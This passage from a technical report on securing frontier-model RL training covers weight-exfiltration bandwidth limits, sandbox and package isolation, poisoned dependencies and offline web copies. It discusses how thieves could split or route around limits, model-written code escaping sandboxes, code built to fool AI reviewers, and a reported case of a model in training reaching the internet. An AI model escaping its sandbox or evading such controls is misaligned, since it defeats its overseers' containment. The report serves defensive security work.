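synchronisation = 1,000,000,000,000 bytes ÷ 600 seconds ≈ 1.7 gigabytes per second

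Synchronisation needs more than 50,000 times the traffic the limit allows. This ratio is the number of ten-minute periods in a year, so it doesn't depend on the size of the model. The calculation assumes that one copy crosses the boundary and the rollout machines share it among themselves. If every server downloaded its own copy, the traffic would be many times higher.

Some runs synchronise much less often. *NeMo-DCR* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2026) cites a measurement for Kimi K2 in which rollouts took 12,202 seconds, or 87 per cent of one RL step, so the whole step took almost four hours. Sending a terabyte that often still needs about 70 megabytes per second, over 2,000 times the limit. But slow steps make it more plausible for couriers to carry the weights on drives. A second site that received a drive once a day would be about six updates behind, well within the 16 that Chen and colleagues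 allowed.

If the weights are delivered over an ordinary network, a transfer limit strict enough to stop theft also stops training, so the rollout fleet has to be on the same side of that limit as the training machines.

### Tool traffic is a closer call

When the fleet is inside the boundary, the weights no longer cross it, but text still does if the sandboxes are outside. A fleet that produces a million tokens per second, at about four bytes each, generates 4 megabytes of text per second, roughly 125 times the limit.

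A frontier developer could reach a million tokens per second, though that is a high rate. In the first of Chen and colleagues' runs, 192 rollout chips finished 1.95 usable rollouts per second, each with at most about 32,000 tokens. That is at most about 64,000 tokens per second, so a million would take around 3,000 chips at the same rate per chip, not counting rollouts that the system discarded.

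Most of those tokens don't have to leave if the developer strips out the model's reasoning. If commands and patches make up a tenth of the text, the traffic falls to 400 kilobytes per second. Ordinary compression might shrink that to a quarter, or 100 kilobytes per second, which is still about three times the limit. These fractions are my guesses, and an agent that writes whole files would send much more.

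| Outgoing traffic | Rate | Multiple of the limit | Time to copy out a terabyte at that rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full weights every 10 minutes | 1.7 GB/s | 50,000 | 10 minutes |
| Full weights every 4 hours | 70 MB/s | 2,200 | 4 hours |
| 2 per cent of the weights every 10 minutes | 33 MB/s | 1,050 | 8 hours |
| All text from the fleet | 4 MB/s | 125 | 3 days |
| Commands and patches only | 400 kB/s | 13 | 4 weeks |
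| The same, compressed | 100 kB/s | 3 | 4 months |

The last column shows how long stealing the weights would take if the developer raised the limit to fit the traffic. Four months may be acceptable, particularly if guards and monitoring have a good chance of noticing a theft that slow. Eight hours offers very little protection. With a fleet ten times larger, even compressed commands would again need about 30 times the original limit, so the developer would have to revisit the decision as the fleet grows.

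### Sending only the weights that changed

RL changes very few of the model's stored weights at each step. Training and rollout machines commonly store each weight in 16 bits, which is too coarse to register most updates. A weight of about 0.02, for example, can change only in jumps of about 0.00012. At the learning rate Jiang and colleagues used, an update moves a weight by roughly 0.000001, so it usually takes more than a hundred updates in the same direction to cause one jump. In the six models they measured, 0.6 to 1.2 per cent of the stored values changed per step early in training. In other runs the figure was about 2 per cent.

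A full checkpoint of a trillion-parameter model took 87.5 minutes to travel between two Amazon cloud regions, while the researchers' system delivered an update to a model of this size in two and a half to five minutes, even when they made more weights change than normal. *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL* (2026) reports sending less than a hundredth of the usual data in a live run over the public internet, without any effect on training.

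Fireworks AI reports an average update of about 20 gigabytes for a checkpoint of about a terabyte. Sending an update that size every ten minutes would require 33 megabytes per second, which is still far above the limit. At 32 kilobytes per second, a single update would take about a week to send.

Partial updates also don't remove the need for full ones. In its documentation, Fireworks AI tells developers to send a complete snapshot at the first training step and again every 20 to 30 steps, so that one corrupted update doesn't spoil all the later ones. A newly added machine also needs the whole model. With these snapshots, the saving in the company's example was about 94 per cent over 50 steps, compared with 98 per cent for an individual update.

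Even with compression, every rollout site still ends up with the complete model. Compression also makes the weights easier to send to distant sites, so developers will probably use more of them, which makes the weights slightly harder to secure.

### Moving the sandboxes or splitting the limit

If the sandboxes are inside the same boundary as the rollout fleet, tool traffic doesn't cross the boundary, and the developer can keep the limit at 32 kilobytes per second or lower. But the boundary then has to enclose a lot of ordinary computing. The *Composer 2 Technical Report* describes a system in which each cluster can manage hundreds of thousands of sandboxes and start more than 500 per second. Each sandbox is a separate virtual machine that can run a full development environment, including a browser.

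This leaves the inside of the boundary exposed. If model-written code escapes its sandbox and finds a route to the rollout machines, no bandwidth limit separates it from the weights. The draft SL5 standard avoids this by keeping such code out of its weight enclaves.

A compromise is to set two bandwidth limits. The link between the rollout fleet and the sandboxes could carry 4 megabytes per second, while the link from the sandboxes to the outside world carries 32 kilobytes per second or is closed. A thief who controlled a sandbox server could collect the whole model in about three days, but would then need another year to send it out at 32 kilobytes per second. If normal tool traffic used 90 per cent of the inner link, a thief trying not to disturb it would need a month to collect the model.

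The weakness is that anyone with physical access to the sandbox servers could wait for the weights to arrive there and carry them out on a drive. Those servers therefore need careful guarding, even though they are not supposed to hold weights.

A thief can also copy the model faster by using several sites' outside links at once. Suppose ten sites each hold the model, and each site's link is capped so that copying the model through it would take a year. A thief inside all ten could copy a different tenth from each and have the whole model in about five weeks. To keep the copying time at a year, the developer has to limit the links' combined rate, which here means cutting each site's cap to a tenth.

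### Encrypting the weights on the chip

Encrypted accelerator memory makes most copies of the weights useless to a thief. Thiergart and colleagues propose a design in which each AI chip has its own identity and a protected store for keys. The chip can prove which chip it is and what code it is running, and the developer could require this proof before giving it a key. The weights stay encrypted outside the chip.

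If this worked completely, the rollout fleet could be almost anywhere, since encrypted updates could cross the boundary at any speed. Large fleets would also be much less worrying, because the number of copies matters less when nobody can read them.

Current RL software isn't built for encrypted accelerators, however. The system that Jiang and colleagues describe keeps the previous version of the weights in the training servers' main memory to find out which weights changed, and this copy takes up slightly more space than the checkpoint itself. ByteDance's system also sometimes moves a copy into server memory, for instance to receive new weights from another data centre while the GPUs keep working. A developer using encrypted accelerators would have to move these steps onto the chips or find a way to do them on encrypted data.

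The chip also has to work on unencrypted weights while it calculates, so Thiergart and colleagues call for physical tamper protection around its memory and processing cores. They also want encrypted links between chips, which matter because a single copy of a very large model may be spread over 16 of them. Current chips lack protection against physical attack. This gap is especially serious when the chips are in somebody else's data centre, where an attacker may have physical access to them.

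Even perfect encryption protects only the weights. An attacker who took over the software that sends tasks to the rollout fleet could still query the model and train an imitation on its answers, or tamper with the rewards.

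## Supplying packages and container images to isolated coding environments

Coding sandboxes never hold the model's weights, but they run a lot of third-party software, nearly all of it from the public internet. Whether RL on coding tasks can run behind an air gap depends largely on whether a developer can collect that software before the run or must fetch it while the model works.

### What one repair task contains

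The calendar task starts from a commit, a saved version of the library's code, from just before its programmers fixed the bug. To run, the library needs a particular version of Python, several other packages, the packages those depend on, and sometimes system software such as a compiler. All of this goes into the container image. The tests come from the programmers' fix.

In *SWE-rebench V2*, Badertdinov, Nekrashevich and colleagues (2026) automatically produce such tasks from GitHub pull requests, which are proposed changes to a project. Their program separates the test changes from the other changes, adds the new tests to the old code, and runs the project's whole test suite before and after applying the fix. They keep a task only if at least one test fails before the fix and passes after it, and three repeat runs give the same results. Each image includes the dependencies, so the tests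 can run without downloading anything.

Cutting off the internet can improve training on tasks like this. The library's programmers fixed the bug long ago, so a model with internet access could download a later release and copy the fix. *daVinci-Env* (Fu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) discarded every recorded attempt that used `git pull`, which fetches newer code, to keep the model from learning to do this.

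### How much storage the images take

The number of tasks in a collection is a poor guide to its size. *SWE-MiniSandbox* (Yuan, Wu and colleagues, 2026) compares several collections, and Badertdinov and colleagues give the total for their own.

| Collection | Tasks | Projects | Image storage | Storage per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-Gym | 2,400 | 11 | 6 TB | 2.5 GB |
| SWE-bench Verified | 500 | 12 | 605 GB | 1.2 GB |
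| SWE-rebench V2 | 32,079 | 3,617 | 29 TB | 0.9 GB |
| SWE-smith | 50,000 | 128 | 295 GB | 6 MB |
| SWE-Mirror | 60,000 | 40 | 100 GB | under 2 MB |

SWE-Gym has a separate image for every task. In *SWE-smith* (2025), a program plants new bugs in a fixed version of each project, so 50,000 tasks need only 125 images. A developer with an isolated site can import these images once and then keep making harder tasks inside the boundary as the model improves. Badertdinov and colleagues caution that artificial bugs may lack the noise and ambiguity of real bug reports, so a developer would probably want both artificial and real bugs.

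The collections have grown quickly. The original SWE-rebench had about 21,300 tasks. Fu and colleagues released 45,320 environments from 12,800 projects. In *SWE-Universe*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built 807,693 from 52,960 projects for Alibaba's Qwen models. Images consist of layers, and Alibaba's registry saves space by storing each shared layer only once.

*DeepSeek Elastic Compute (DSec)* (Huang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) describes DeepSeek's sandbox system, which holds petabytes of images and layers. One unit of about 160 servers runs about 3 million sandboxes a day. The servers read only the parts of an image they need from shared storage, because jobs in a test took 1.7 times as long when servers copied whole images first. All of this traffic can stay inside an isolated site. Renting extra servers elsewhere is harder to reconcile with isolation. *Beam Model Technical Report*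 (2026) describes a sandbox service that needed capacity from several locations and providers to keep up with training.

A developer can also store compressed copies of each project's Python packages instead of full images. Yuan and colleagues did this and cut SWE-smith's storage from 295 GB to 13.5 GB. Models trained this way improved about as much as models trained with containers. However, the method suits only projects with simple installations. Yuan and colleagues kept only the 20,000 or so SWE-smith tasks that worked with the default commands, and used 1,600 of them for RL. The method also separates tasks less strongly than virtual machines do.

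*SWE-World* (2026) trains coding agents without running the projects in containers. One model predicts what the agent's commands would produce, and another predicts the reward. The developer has far less software to import, but a wrong prediction can reward a patch that doesn't work.

### Builds that fail and recipes that decay

The container images must be built first, and published success rates range from about 2 to 94 per cent. The lowest rate comes from *SWE-Compass* (2025), where 30 experts then raised it to about 8 per cent by repairing failed builds. In *Large-Scale Terminal Agentic Trajectory Generation from Dockerized Environments* (2026), only 9 per cent of a random sample of projects that already had a Dockerfile, the usual set of instructions for building an image, built successfully. Badertdinov and colleagues gave an AI agent one attempt to set up each project, and about 20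 per cent worked.

Agents succeed much more often when they can make several attempts and test their own work. In a smaller test by Badertdinov and colleagues, allowing ten attempts instead of one raised their best agent's success rate from 27 to 63 per cent. Letting Alibaba's agent test and revise its work raised its success rate from 82.6 to 94 per cent on pull requests kept aside for testing, though it reached only 75.9 per cent on a much larger filtered set. *Graph-Guided Repository Environment Construction* (2026) reports building 180 images from 200 projects, a rate of 90 per cent, but it counts every image that builds as a success. Alibaba's stricter standard also requires a test that fails on the broken code and passes on the repaired code.

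A developer can deal with these failures before anything crosses the boundary. Badertdinov and colleagues ran 583,809 builds to get 32,079 tasks, about 18 per task kept. Fu and colleagues spent $891,000 on construction. Their builds often timed out while downloading Python and other dependencies, until the team prepared common base images, used package mirrors and kept local copies of the projects. It makes sense to do this work on connected machines that hold no secret weights, and to import only the finished images.

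The developer can use a specialised model outside the boundary to build coding environments while its secret frontier model trains inside. Chen and colleagues trained a fairly small model for this job, and it succeeded on 78.4 per cent of a test set, against 77.8 per cent for Anthropic's much more general Claude Opus 4.5.

A Dockerfile alone does not reliably preserve an environment. In *Docker Does Not Guarantee Reproducibility*, Malka, Zacchiroli and Zimmermann (2026) reran 5,298 builds that had worked between July and October 2023. Less than two years later, only 72 per cent still worked. Even the successful builds often installed different package versions. Of the 1,096 pairs of old and new images whose packages they could compare, only 70 had identical versions. In half the pairs, at least 22.6 per cent of the packages had changed version.

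Downloading old images isn't dependable. Malka and colleagues found the original location of 3,620 images, but 2,079 of them were no longer accessible. A developer who imports finished images and keeps them therefore has more reliable access to them than a connected developer who expects to download or rebuild them later.

Finished images can also stop working when they are moved to different servers. Fu and colleagues cut the original SWE-rebench collection from 21,300 tasks to 18,800 because some environments could not run the known-correct patch on the team's servers. An isolated developer should expect similar losses and test every task after importing it.

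### Three ways to supply packages

A developer can put everything a task needs into its image in advance. Another option is a package mirror frozen at a fixed date. Staff copy some or all of a public registry, screen the copy, and carry it across the boundary. Sandboxes then install packages from that copy. A pull-through proxy is more convenient because it downloads any missing package from the public registry when a sandbox requests it.

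| | Images built in advance | Dated mirror, imported one way | Pull-through proxy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Storage | From a few megabytes to a few gigabytes per task | Every package and version that staff choose to copy | Only packages that somebody has requested |
| Freshness | Fixed when the image is built | Fixed until the next import | Current |
| Outside connection during training | None | None | Continuous |
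| Tasks where the model picks its packages | It can use only what the image contains | It can use anything in the copy | It can use anything in the registry |

Container images built in advance are usually enough for repair tasks. The project's programmers chose its dependencies years ago, and newer packages may break the tests. The original fix rarely needs a package that the project didn't already use, though a model might try a different fix that needs one.

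Other coding tasks are more open. A model writing a web application from scratch may reasonably choose among dozens of packages. Setting up an unfamiliar project is even harder to prepare for, because the whole task is to find and install the right packages, and an image that already contained them would leave the model nothing to practise. Alibaba's builder model learned from successful attempts at this kind of setup.

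A dated mirror can support this kind of training because it can hold many versions of each package, which still lets the model choose badly, read the error message and try again. Even a complete copy of a registry lacks some needed files, because some installers download them from other websites. The developer could log every failed request and include the missing items in the next import. A list of package names is short enough for staff to read before it leaves the site.

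The mirror also has to suit tasks from different years. If it offers a release that includes the fix for the calendar bug, the model could install that release and copy the solution. The mirror therefore needs a cut-off date for each task, or at least a block on later versions of the project under repair.

Existing training systems mix these methods. When a task has no image, *LEGO-RL* describes building one on the spot with fixed dependency versions. Behind an air gap, that would require a mirror. A sample sandbox request from Huang and colleagues allows access to PyPI, the public registry for Python packages, but blocks npm, the JavaScript equivalent. DeepSeek's sandboxes may reach outside networks, while its training servers can communicate with them only through a single gateway. This helps protect the weights but leaves the model a possible route to the internet.

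A site that uses a pull-through proxy also isn't air-gapped, because package requests leave the site and files from the registry come back. The proxy can refuse unknown addresses and record every request, but security then depends on those rules and on the proxy's software. A proxy is most convenient early in a project, when researchers don't yet know what their tasks will need. It is harder to justify for a long run on tasks that staff have already tested.

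### Importing a collection, step by step

Suppose a developer wants to use SWE-rebench V2 at an air-gapped site. Its images take up 26.36 tebibytes, or about 29 terabytes:

29,000 GB ÷ 32,079 tasks ≈ 0.9 GB per task

Two 20-terabyte drives could hold the collection. Transferring it over a one-way link at 10 gigabits per second would take about six and a half hours. An outbound bandwidth limit would not slow the transfer, because the data is coming in.

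Next, the developer has to check that the tasks still work. Yan and colleagues do this before training by confirming that the known-correct patch passes and an empty patch fails. The check takes 0.06 to 0.14 sandbox-hours per task, or about 1,900 to 4,500 for the whole collection. Running 1,000 sandboxes at once would finish it in a few hours. If 2.2 per cent of the tasks gave the wrong result without outside access, as in Amazon's test of 500 patches, the developer would have to repair or drop about 700 of them.

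Screening is harder to estimate. For illustration, suppose an automated scanner flags one image in a hundred and a person needs an hour to examine each flagged image. The next table applies these numbers to SWE-rebench V2 and to a collection as large as Alibaba's, assuming the same average image size.

| | 32,079 tasks | 807,693 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Storage | 29 TB | 730 TB |
| Transfer at 10 gigabits per second | 6.4 hours | 6.8 days |
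| Checking that tasks work | 1,900–4,500 sandbox-hours | 48,000–113,000 sandbox-hours |
| Tasks to repair or drop | 700 | 18,000 |
| Human review | 320 hours | 8,100 hours |

If every image were as large as SWE-Gym's, the bigger collection would take about 2 petabytes. Shared layers would reduce that, perhaps by a lot, but a frontier developer could afford the storage either way. The checking is also manageable. Amazon has run nearly 12,000 sandboxes at once, and at that rate the larger job would take about half a day.

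Human review takes much longer. At 40 hours a week, one person would need eight weeks for the smaller collection and almost four years for the larger one. A team of ten could review the larger collection in about five months. Reviewing each shared layer once, instead of again in every image, would avoid much of this work. The developer could also begin training on the first reviewed batch while reviewers checked the rest.

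A developer may not need a huge collection of images for every run. Each of Amazon's 122 production runs used between 24 and 88 task images. Those runs trained a fairly small model on a small set of tasks, so they are weak evidence of what a frontier run needs, but they suggest that a developer could start with a modest import.

### OpenAI's package service

Before July 2026, OpenAI ran training and evaluation tasks in separate containers, which could include a command line, Python, a browser and a package installer. Some tasks were meant to run without internet or tool access, while others needed to install packages or browse the web.

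Sandboxes that needed packages were supposed to get them from OpenAI's internal mirrors instead of public registries. This reduced direct contact with the outside and made installations more reliable. For some tasks, OpenAI also provided a web cache (see "Replacing live web access and outside services"). Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* reports that the package service became a route to the internet in the July 2026 incident.

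A package server that can reach both the sandboxes and the internet is part of the isolation boundary and needs as much protection as the firewall. A package mirror fixed at a set date avoids creating this route to the internet if its server has no outside connection and staff load it through a separate one-way import.

OpenAI has since limited outgoing traffic from its research clusters to a short list of approved destinations. Network gateways and separate firewalls enforce the limits, and further controls are meant to stop a compromised service from changing them. High-risk tasks are not allowed to reach the internet, either directly or through another service, but they can use a cached web service where a workflow needs it. Their code must run in virtual machines, with one layer of network controls around the sandbox and another around the cluster.

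The company is also isolating, restricting or replacing the supporting services that these sandboxes can still use. This is sensible, but it leaves more to maintain than an air gap would, because every approved destination is another system to keep secure, and an update to a service may make a previously safe rule unsafe.

### Poisoned dependencies

Cutting the outside connection does not protect against malicious code in the imported files. A poisoned package in the training software is much more serious than one in a sandbox, because it could run next to the weights, while the one in the sandbox could corrupt the reward. This is one reason for the signing rule in weight enclaves.

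Public registries have had several serious compromises. In September 2025, attackers tricked the maintainer of very popular npm packages into revealing login details, then published malicious versions of 18 packages. Other programmers noticed within hours. Later that month, a self-spreading program called Shai-Hulud used stolen credentials to infect more than 500 npm packages. In the 2024 attack on XZ Utils, a compression tool that many Linux systems include, the attacker spent about two years gaining trust within the project before adding a backdoor, which went unnoticed for about five weeks.

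Four common defences catch different parts of the problem.

| Defence | How it works | What it catches | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pinning | Accept only an exact version with a known fingerprint | A file that changes after the developer chose it | Malicious code already in that version |
| Signing | Check the publisher's digital signature | A file from someone without the publisher's key | A stolen key or a dishonest maintainer |
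| Delay | Wait before accepting a new release | Attacks that others discover during the wait | Attacks that stay hidden for longer |
| Reproducible builds | Build the program again from source and compare the results | A program that doesn't match its published source | Malicious code in the source itself |

Delay does particularly little harm to repair tasks. The tasks in SWE-rebench V2 date from 2014 to 2025, so most need old packages that the public has had years to examine. A two-week wait would have kept out the malicious npm releases that programmers noticed within hours. The XZ backdoor would have got through a two-week wait but not a six-week one. Delay hurts open-ended tasks a little more because the model can't practise with the newest tools.

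At Amazon, Yan and colleagues identify each container image by its digest, a fingerprint of its contents, because an ordinary name can point to a different image after an update. This ensures that the model and the grader use the same software, but not that the software was clean when Amazon first chose it.

Reproducible builds would have helped detect the XZ backdoor. Part of it was in the release files but missing from the public source repository, so a program built from the repository would have differed from one built from the release. But the method is hard to apply to ordinary container images. None of the images that Malka and colleagues rebuilt had the same overall fingerprint as the original, and only four had identical files throughout. Changed dates and package versions caused harmless differences, so a mismatch alone can't identify a malicious image.

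Malka and colleagues point to better results from some Linux distributions, including Debian, and from functional package managers, which describe all of a program's inputs and can still produce container images. An isolated developer could build its common base images this way. Converting the dependencies of thousands of old projects would take much more work, and some old packages may never build identically.

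### How far to trust the screening

Thiergart and colleagues require all imports, including code and configuration files as well as training data, to go through a staging area and automated screening. Anything the scanner flags or can't process stays in quarantine. People then review either all the quarantined items or a sample of them large enough to test how well the scanner works, and they examine riskier material more closely.

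Thiergart and colleagues doubt that this will stop a sophisticated attacker. They warn in particular about code written to deceive the AI systems that review it, and about attackers who plant related material in both software and training data. Each part of such a combined attack might look harmless to a reviewer who sees only that part.

Coding tasks are harder to scan when a developer is training a model to find security flaws, because the developer will deliberately import vulnerable programs and examples of attacks. A strict scanner would flag much of this material, while a lenient one might let a real attack through. The developer could import security tasks separately and give them more human review, but few people are qualified to review them.

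The air gap still limits what a poisoned package can do. Many attacks on registries aim to steal passwords or keys, but a package that can't reach the internet has no easy way to send them to the attacker. If the sandboxes are outside the weight enclave, the package can't read the weights either. It could still tamper with rewards, because that needs no outside connection.

Amazon's check before training would expose crude tampering, such as a test program that passes everything. It rejected two tasks in which an empty patch passed, although these were probably ordinary faults. A careful attacker could write a package that behaves correctly during the check and changes the result only under rarer conditions. If each task had a separate image, such a package might affect a few tasks out of thousands. SWE-smith's method shares images between tasks, so one poisoned image could affect about 400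 of them, but the developer would have only 125 images to inspect.

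## Replacing live web access and outside services

A developer can import software before a run because it knows roughly which packages its tasks need. Web research is harder to prepare for because the model selects pages during the run. Agents in training may also use search engines, online services, grading models and practice sites that run on other companies' machines. These tasks can run behind an air gap only if something inside the boundary can replace each outside resource they use.

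### What agents use besides packages

| Outside service | What goes out during a rollout | Replacement inside the boundary | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search engine | Queries | A search program for stored pages, or a model that imitates a search engine | Results differ from the real engine's |
| Web pages | Page addresses | Stored copies | Some pages are missing or out of date |
| Sites where the agent acts, such as shops | Clicks and form entries | An imitation site with its own database | Simplified behaviour |
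| Application interfaces (APIs), through which programs request data or services | Requests | Recorded answers or an imitation service | Nobody recorded the answer to an unexpected request |
| Grading by another model | The agent's answers | A grading model on the developer's own chips | Other companies' closed models are unavailable |
| Environments that a vendor hosts | Every action the agent takes | The vendor's software in a container image | The vendor has to agree to hand it over |

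Grading is the easiest of these to bring inside. Many tasks have no test program, so a second model scores the answer against a rubric, a list of what a good answer should contain. Kourabi and Patel report that people still write most rubrics, and that laboratories often hire doctors, lawyers or finance professionals through contractor firms to do it. Rubrics are short texts that staff can import along with the tasks, and the grader can be one of the developer's older models or an open one. Sending answers to a competitor's model would be unwise even without an air gap, because it would give the competitor samples of a secret model's work. Some contractors also grade answers themselves, so they would have to work inside the boundary or the developer would have to export the answers to them.

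Vendors now sell imitations of ordinary websites and of workplace software such as Slack, Gmail and Salesforce. One vendor, HUD, makes tools that put a program in a container and add a layer that translates the agent's commands. If the agent asks to click a point on the screen, the layer performs the click and returns the result. A developer can run the container beside its other sandboxes instead of on the vendor's servers.

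If the vendor hosts the environment instead, every action leaves the developer's network, and the reward may come from the vendor too. An intruder at the vendor could then tamper with training without entering the developer's network. Almost all of these vendors are start-ups with fewer than 20 employees, according to Kourabi and Patel, so they are unlikely to keep out a capable state attacker. Kourabi and Patel also believe that Anthropic makes its vendors use particular sandbox frameworks in most subject areas. Shared frameworks should make environments easier to inspect and run in-house.

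### Storing and indexing web pages

Suppose a task asks who designed the current building of a small maritime museum. Training on this task with a stored copy of the web could work as follows.

1. On connected machines that hold no secret weights, a program downloads a large number of pages and records the address and date of each.
2. Another program extracts the text and builds an index, which lists the pages where each word appears. It may also store a numerical summary of each page's meaning, so that a search for "architect" can find a page that says "designed by".
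3. Staff screen the pages and index and carry them across the boundary.
4. During a rollout, the model sends a query to a search server inside the boundary. The server ranks the stored pages and returns titles and short extracts.
5. The model asks to open one of the addresses. The server finds that address in its collection and returns the stored page, or an error if it has no copy.
6. The model answers, and the scorer compares the answer with the one stored with the task.

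The main difficulty is coverage. If each page that a task needs has a 95 per cent chance of being in the collection, and the chances are independent, then a task that needs ten pages will have all of them about 60 per cent of the time:

0.95<sup>10</sup> ≈ 0.60

If a stored copy of the web holds 95 per cent of the pages that tasks need, and pages are missing independently, a task that needs 10 pages has a 60 per cent chance of finding them all. Coverage of 99 per cent raises this to 90 per cent. For a long research task that needs 30 pages, the chances are 21 and 74 per cent. When a necessary page is missing, every attempt will usually fail, and under GRPO the model then learns nothing from the task.

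A developer can avoid most such failures by choosing the stored pages first and then writing a question that those pages answer. This guarantees at least one route to the answer, but the model may still try another sensible route and find a page missing, which could teach it to give up on good ideas.

A billion web pages, stored as cleaned text at 10 kilobytes each, would fill 10 terabytes, about a third as much as the images for SWE-rebench V2. Full pages with pictures and scripts might average 2 megabytes, so a billion of them would fill 2 petabytes. A one-way link at 10 gigabits per second could carry the text in just over two hours and the full pages in about 19 days.

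Screening would take longer, as it does for software. If a scanner flagged one page in 10,000 and a person needed five minutes to check each flagged page, a billion pages would take about 8,300 hours, or four years of one person's work. These rates are guesses. Later imports would each need much less work, because staff would check only new and changed pages.

A fixed collection also allows a fairer GRPO comparison than the live web, because every attempt has access to the same pages. If a site went down during two of eight live attempts, the training program would treat the failures as the model's mistakes and adjust the weights accordingly.

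*Effective Reinforcement Learning for Agentic Search by Recycling Zero-Variance Queries During Training* (2026) describes a simple version of this arrangement. The agent trains on ClueWeb22, a collection of web pages from 2022, and can send up to three queries at a time. The search tool returns cleaned passages directly, so the agent never opens a URL or encounters a dead link. For testing, the researchers switch the agent to live web search. An isolated developer could train an agent the same way if it ran the search service on its own servers.

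Developers can also store only the answers that tools gave earlier. *MTA-Agent* (2026), about an agent that researches questions involving images, describes saving every tool request and response from the creation of the training tasks. When the agent makes a request during training, the program finds the most similar saved request and returns its response if the similarity score is above 0.75. Otherwise the agent gets an error. This needs very little storage and would work for many APIs, but a loose match can return the wrong information, such as a city's population in 2005 when the agent asked about 2015.

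### Imitation sites that an agent can change

A stored page can't take an order or accept a comment, so tasks that involve doing something on a site require a working imitation with its own database. An early example is WebArena, a 2023 research project built to test agents rather than train them. According to Huxiu, it includes a shop, a forum, a content management system and a software collaboration site that researchers can run on their own servers, along with a map and an encyclopaedia. The grader checks the agent's answer if the task is to look up an order, or checks that the right code repository now exists on the site if the task is to create one.

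Even a developer with unrestricted internet access would need imitations for many of these tasks. During RL, a model might try to buy the same pair of shoes hundreds of times, and a real shop would have to ship or cancel every order. The developer can reset an imitation site after each attempt.

The quality of the imitation affects what an agent learns. Microsoft's *Echoverse*, which presents a set of imitation environments for agents that operate computers, argues that developers can already produce such environments in large numbers and should now focus on making them deeper. In a deep environment, information stays consistent across users and screens, and later steps depend on earlier ones. If an agent cancels an order in a shallow imitation of a shop, the order might still appear on the account page. An agent that trains there may learn to press the cancel button without learning to check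 that the cancellation worked.

Microsoft's team repeatedly runs a model in an environment, finds where it fails, and then makes the environment, its tasks or its graders more realistic or more demanding to address those failures. *Echoverse* (2026), the project's technical report, gives results for a 9-billion-parameter model trained on 12 environments. Its average score across 14 sets of tests rose from 36.5 to 67.1 per cent, within 14 points of the much larger frontier model that taught it. Repairing one environment raised the score of a model trained on it from 16.2 to 38.5 per cent.

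The tests on live websites are the most relevant to isolation. Training in shallow environments lowered the model's accuracy on real sites from 80 to 75 per cent. Deep environments that covered the same subject areas raised it from 80 to 85 per cent in one case and from 48 to 65 per cent in another. Skills learned in an offline copy can carry over to the real web, but a poor copy can make the model worse than it was before training. The model learned from a stronger model, so these figures are weaker evidence about RL in particular, although *Echoverse* also describes using the same environments for RL.

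At the usual vendor price of about $20,000 each, 300 imitation sites would cost about $6 million. Detailed imitations presumably cost more, but a frontier developer could still afford many of them.

### Models that imitate a search engine

A developer can also have a language model write the search results instead of using stored pages. An early example is ZeroSearch, which researchers at Alibaba published in 2025. They first trained a model to imitate a search engine by writing either useful or useless documents in response to a query, depending on its instructions. They then trained the agent with RL against this model and raised the share of useless documents over time, so the agent gradually had to get better at telling useful documents from useless ones.

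This approach needs no import apart from the imitating model, and the developer can control how hard each search is. But the imitating model can write only what it learned in training or makes up. For the museum question, it might invent an architect. If the stored answer is correct, training would then penalize the agent for relying on a plausible document, and the agent might learn to rely on its memory over its sources. This matters less for questions about well-known subjects, which the imitating model is likely to get right.

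*SearchGym* (2026) describes a way to avoid false documents. The method creates an artificial world from a set of verified facts and the connections between them, then generates documents that agree with those facts. Every question has an answer the agent can find, and questions get harder as training proceeds. Because the world is artificial, the agent can't answer from memory. An isolated developer could generate new worlds like this inside the boundary whenever the agent had mastered the old ones.

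### Offline training compared with live search

In *ProMMSearchAgent* (2026), researchers trained two copies of an agent that searches for information to answer questions about images. Both copies had identical settings and made one pass through the training questions, but one searched a local collection of Wikipedia pages and the other used live Google results. The copy trained on live results was 1.88 points more accurate on average across five benchmarks. Local training was 13.1 times faster and avoided the fees for live search.

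This loss is small given how much less a local Wikipedia collection contains than Google can find, and a broader stored collection might reduce it. However, the run lasted only one epoch, and the gap could have grown or closed with more training. The loss could also be larger on customers' questions, since Wikipedia may cover them less well than the benchmark questions.

Another comparison, in *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026), favours simulation. RL with simulated search results reached 50.3 per cent on WideSearch, while RL with a live search engine reached 45.6 per cent. WideSearch asks agents to collect many facts on a topic, and the score combines how many of the required facts the agent found with how many of its answers were correct. For the part of training that both runs covered, though, the simulated run was only level or slightly ahead, so some of the difference may come from one run lasting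 longer.

The two agents also came to differ in how many pages they opened. Both learned to search less, going from about 5 searches per attempt to about 3.5, but the agent with simulated search opened more pages, up from 2.5 to 4.0 per attempt, while the one with live search opened fewer, down to 1.5. The researchers had designed the simulator to leave important details out of its short extracts, so the agent had to read full pages to do well, whereas real extracts often contained the answer.

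This shows that a developer can use simulation to teach an agent a useful habit that live search would not. The agent also picks up the simulator's peculiarities, including any the developer did not intend. Reading more pages helped on a task that rewards completeness, but would mostly waste time on a quick factual question.

Two other results are encouraging but harder to interpret. A 7-billion-parameter agent trained in *SearchGym*'s artificial world beat ASearcher, which was trained with web access, by an average of 10.6 per cent in relative terms across nine benchmarks. However, the two agents also differed in their training methods and questions. *MTA-Agent* reports that replaying saved responses worked better than training with real tool calls, but the runs with real calls used different sets of questions. In both cases, better questions may explain the improvement.

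These results make it hard to argue that search agents need the live web to learn how to search, but they are weaker evidence about frontier models. A small model has a lot to learn about writing queries and reading results, and it can practise these skills in almost any search environment. A frontier model already does both well, and what it still has to learn may depend more on obscure pages and sites that are hard to use.

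### OpenAI's change in October 2026

In September 2026, an OpenAI model in training gained limited, unintended internet access. On 23 October, OpenAI announced that all RL on its frontier models now uses an offline copy of the web. The company had already used a web cache for some tasks before July, so the change made an existing method mandatory.

OpenAI saves real web pages in advance and indexes them, much as in the museum example. The models can still search, browse, run code and operate a computer, and each task has its own list of permitted tools, files and services. Agents meant to work together can share some of these.

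Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI cuts live internet from all frontier model training* that OpenAI based the decision on the current state of alignment research, monitoring and internet security. The company regards offline training as a temporary precaution and expects to keep the rule until it has better safeguards. OpenAI also points out that live access is riskier during training than after release, because a model in development may not have finished its safety training.

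The rule was still in force in November. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news report, describes monitoring that stops a job automatically if it detects that a model has reached the internet. OpenAI can also cut off a research job's model output within 35 seconds of an order to stop.

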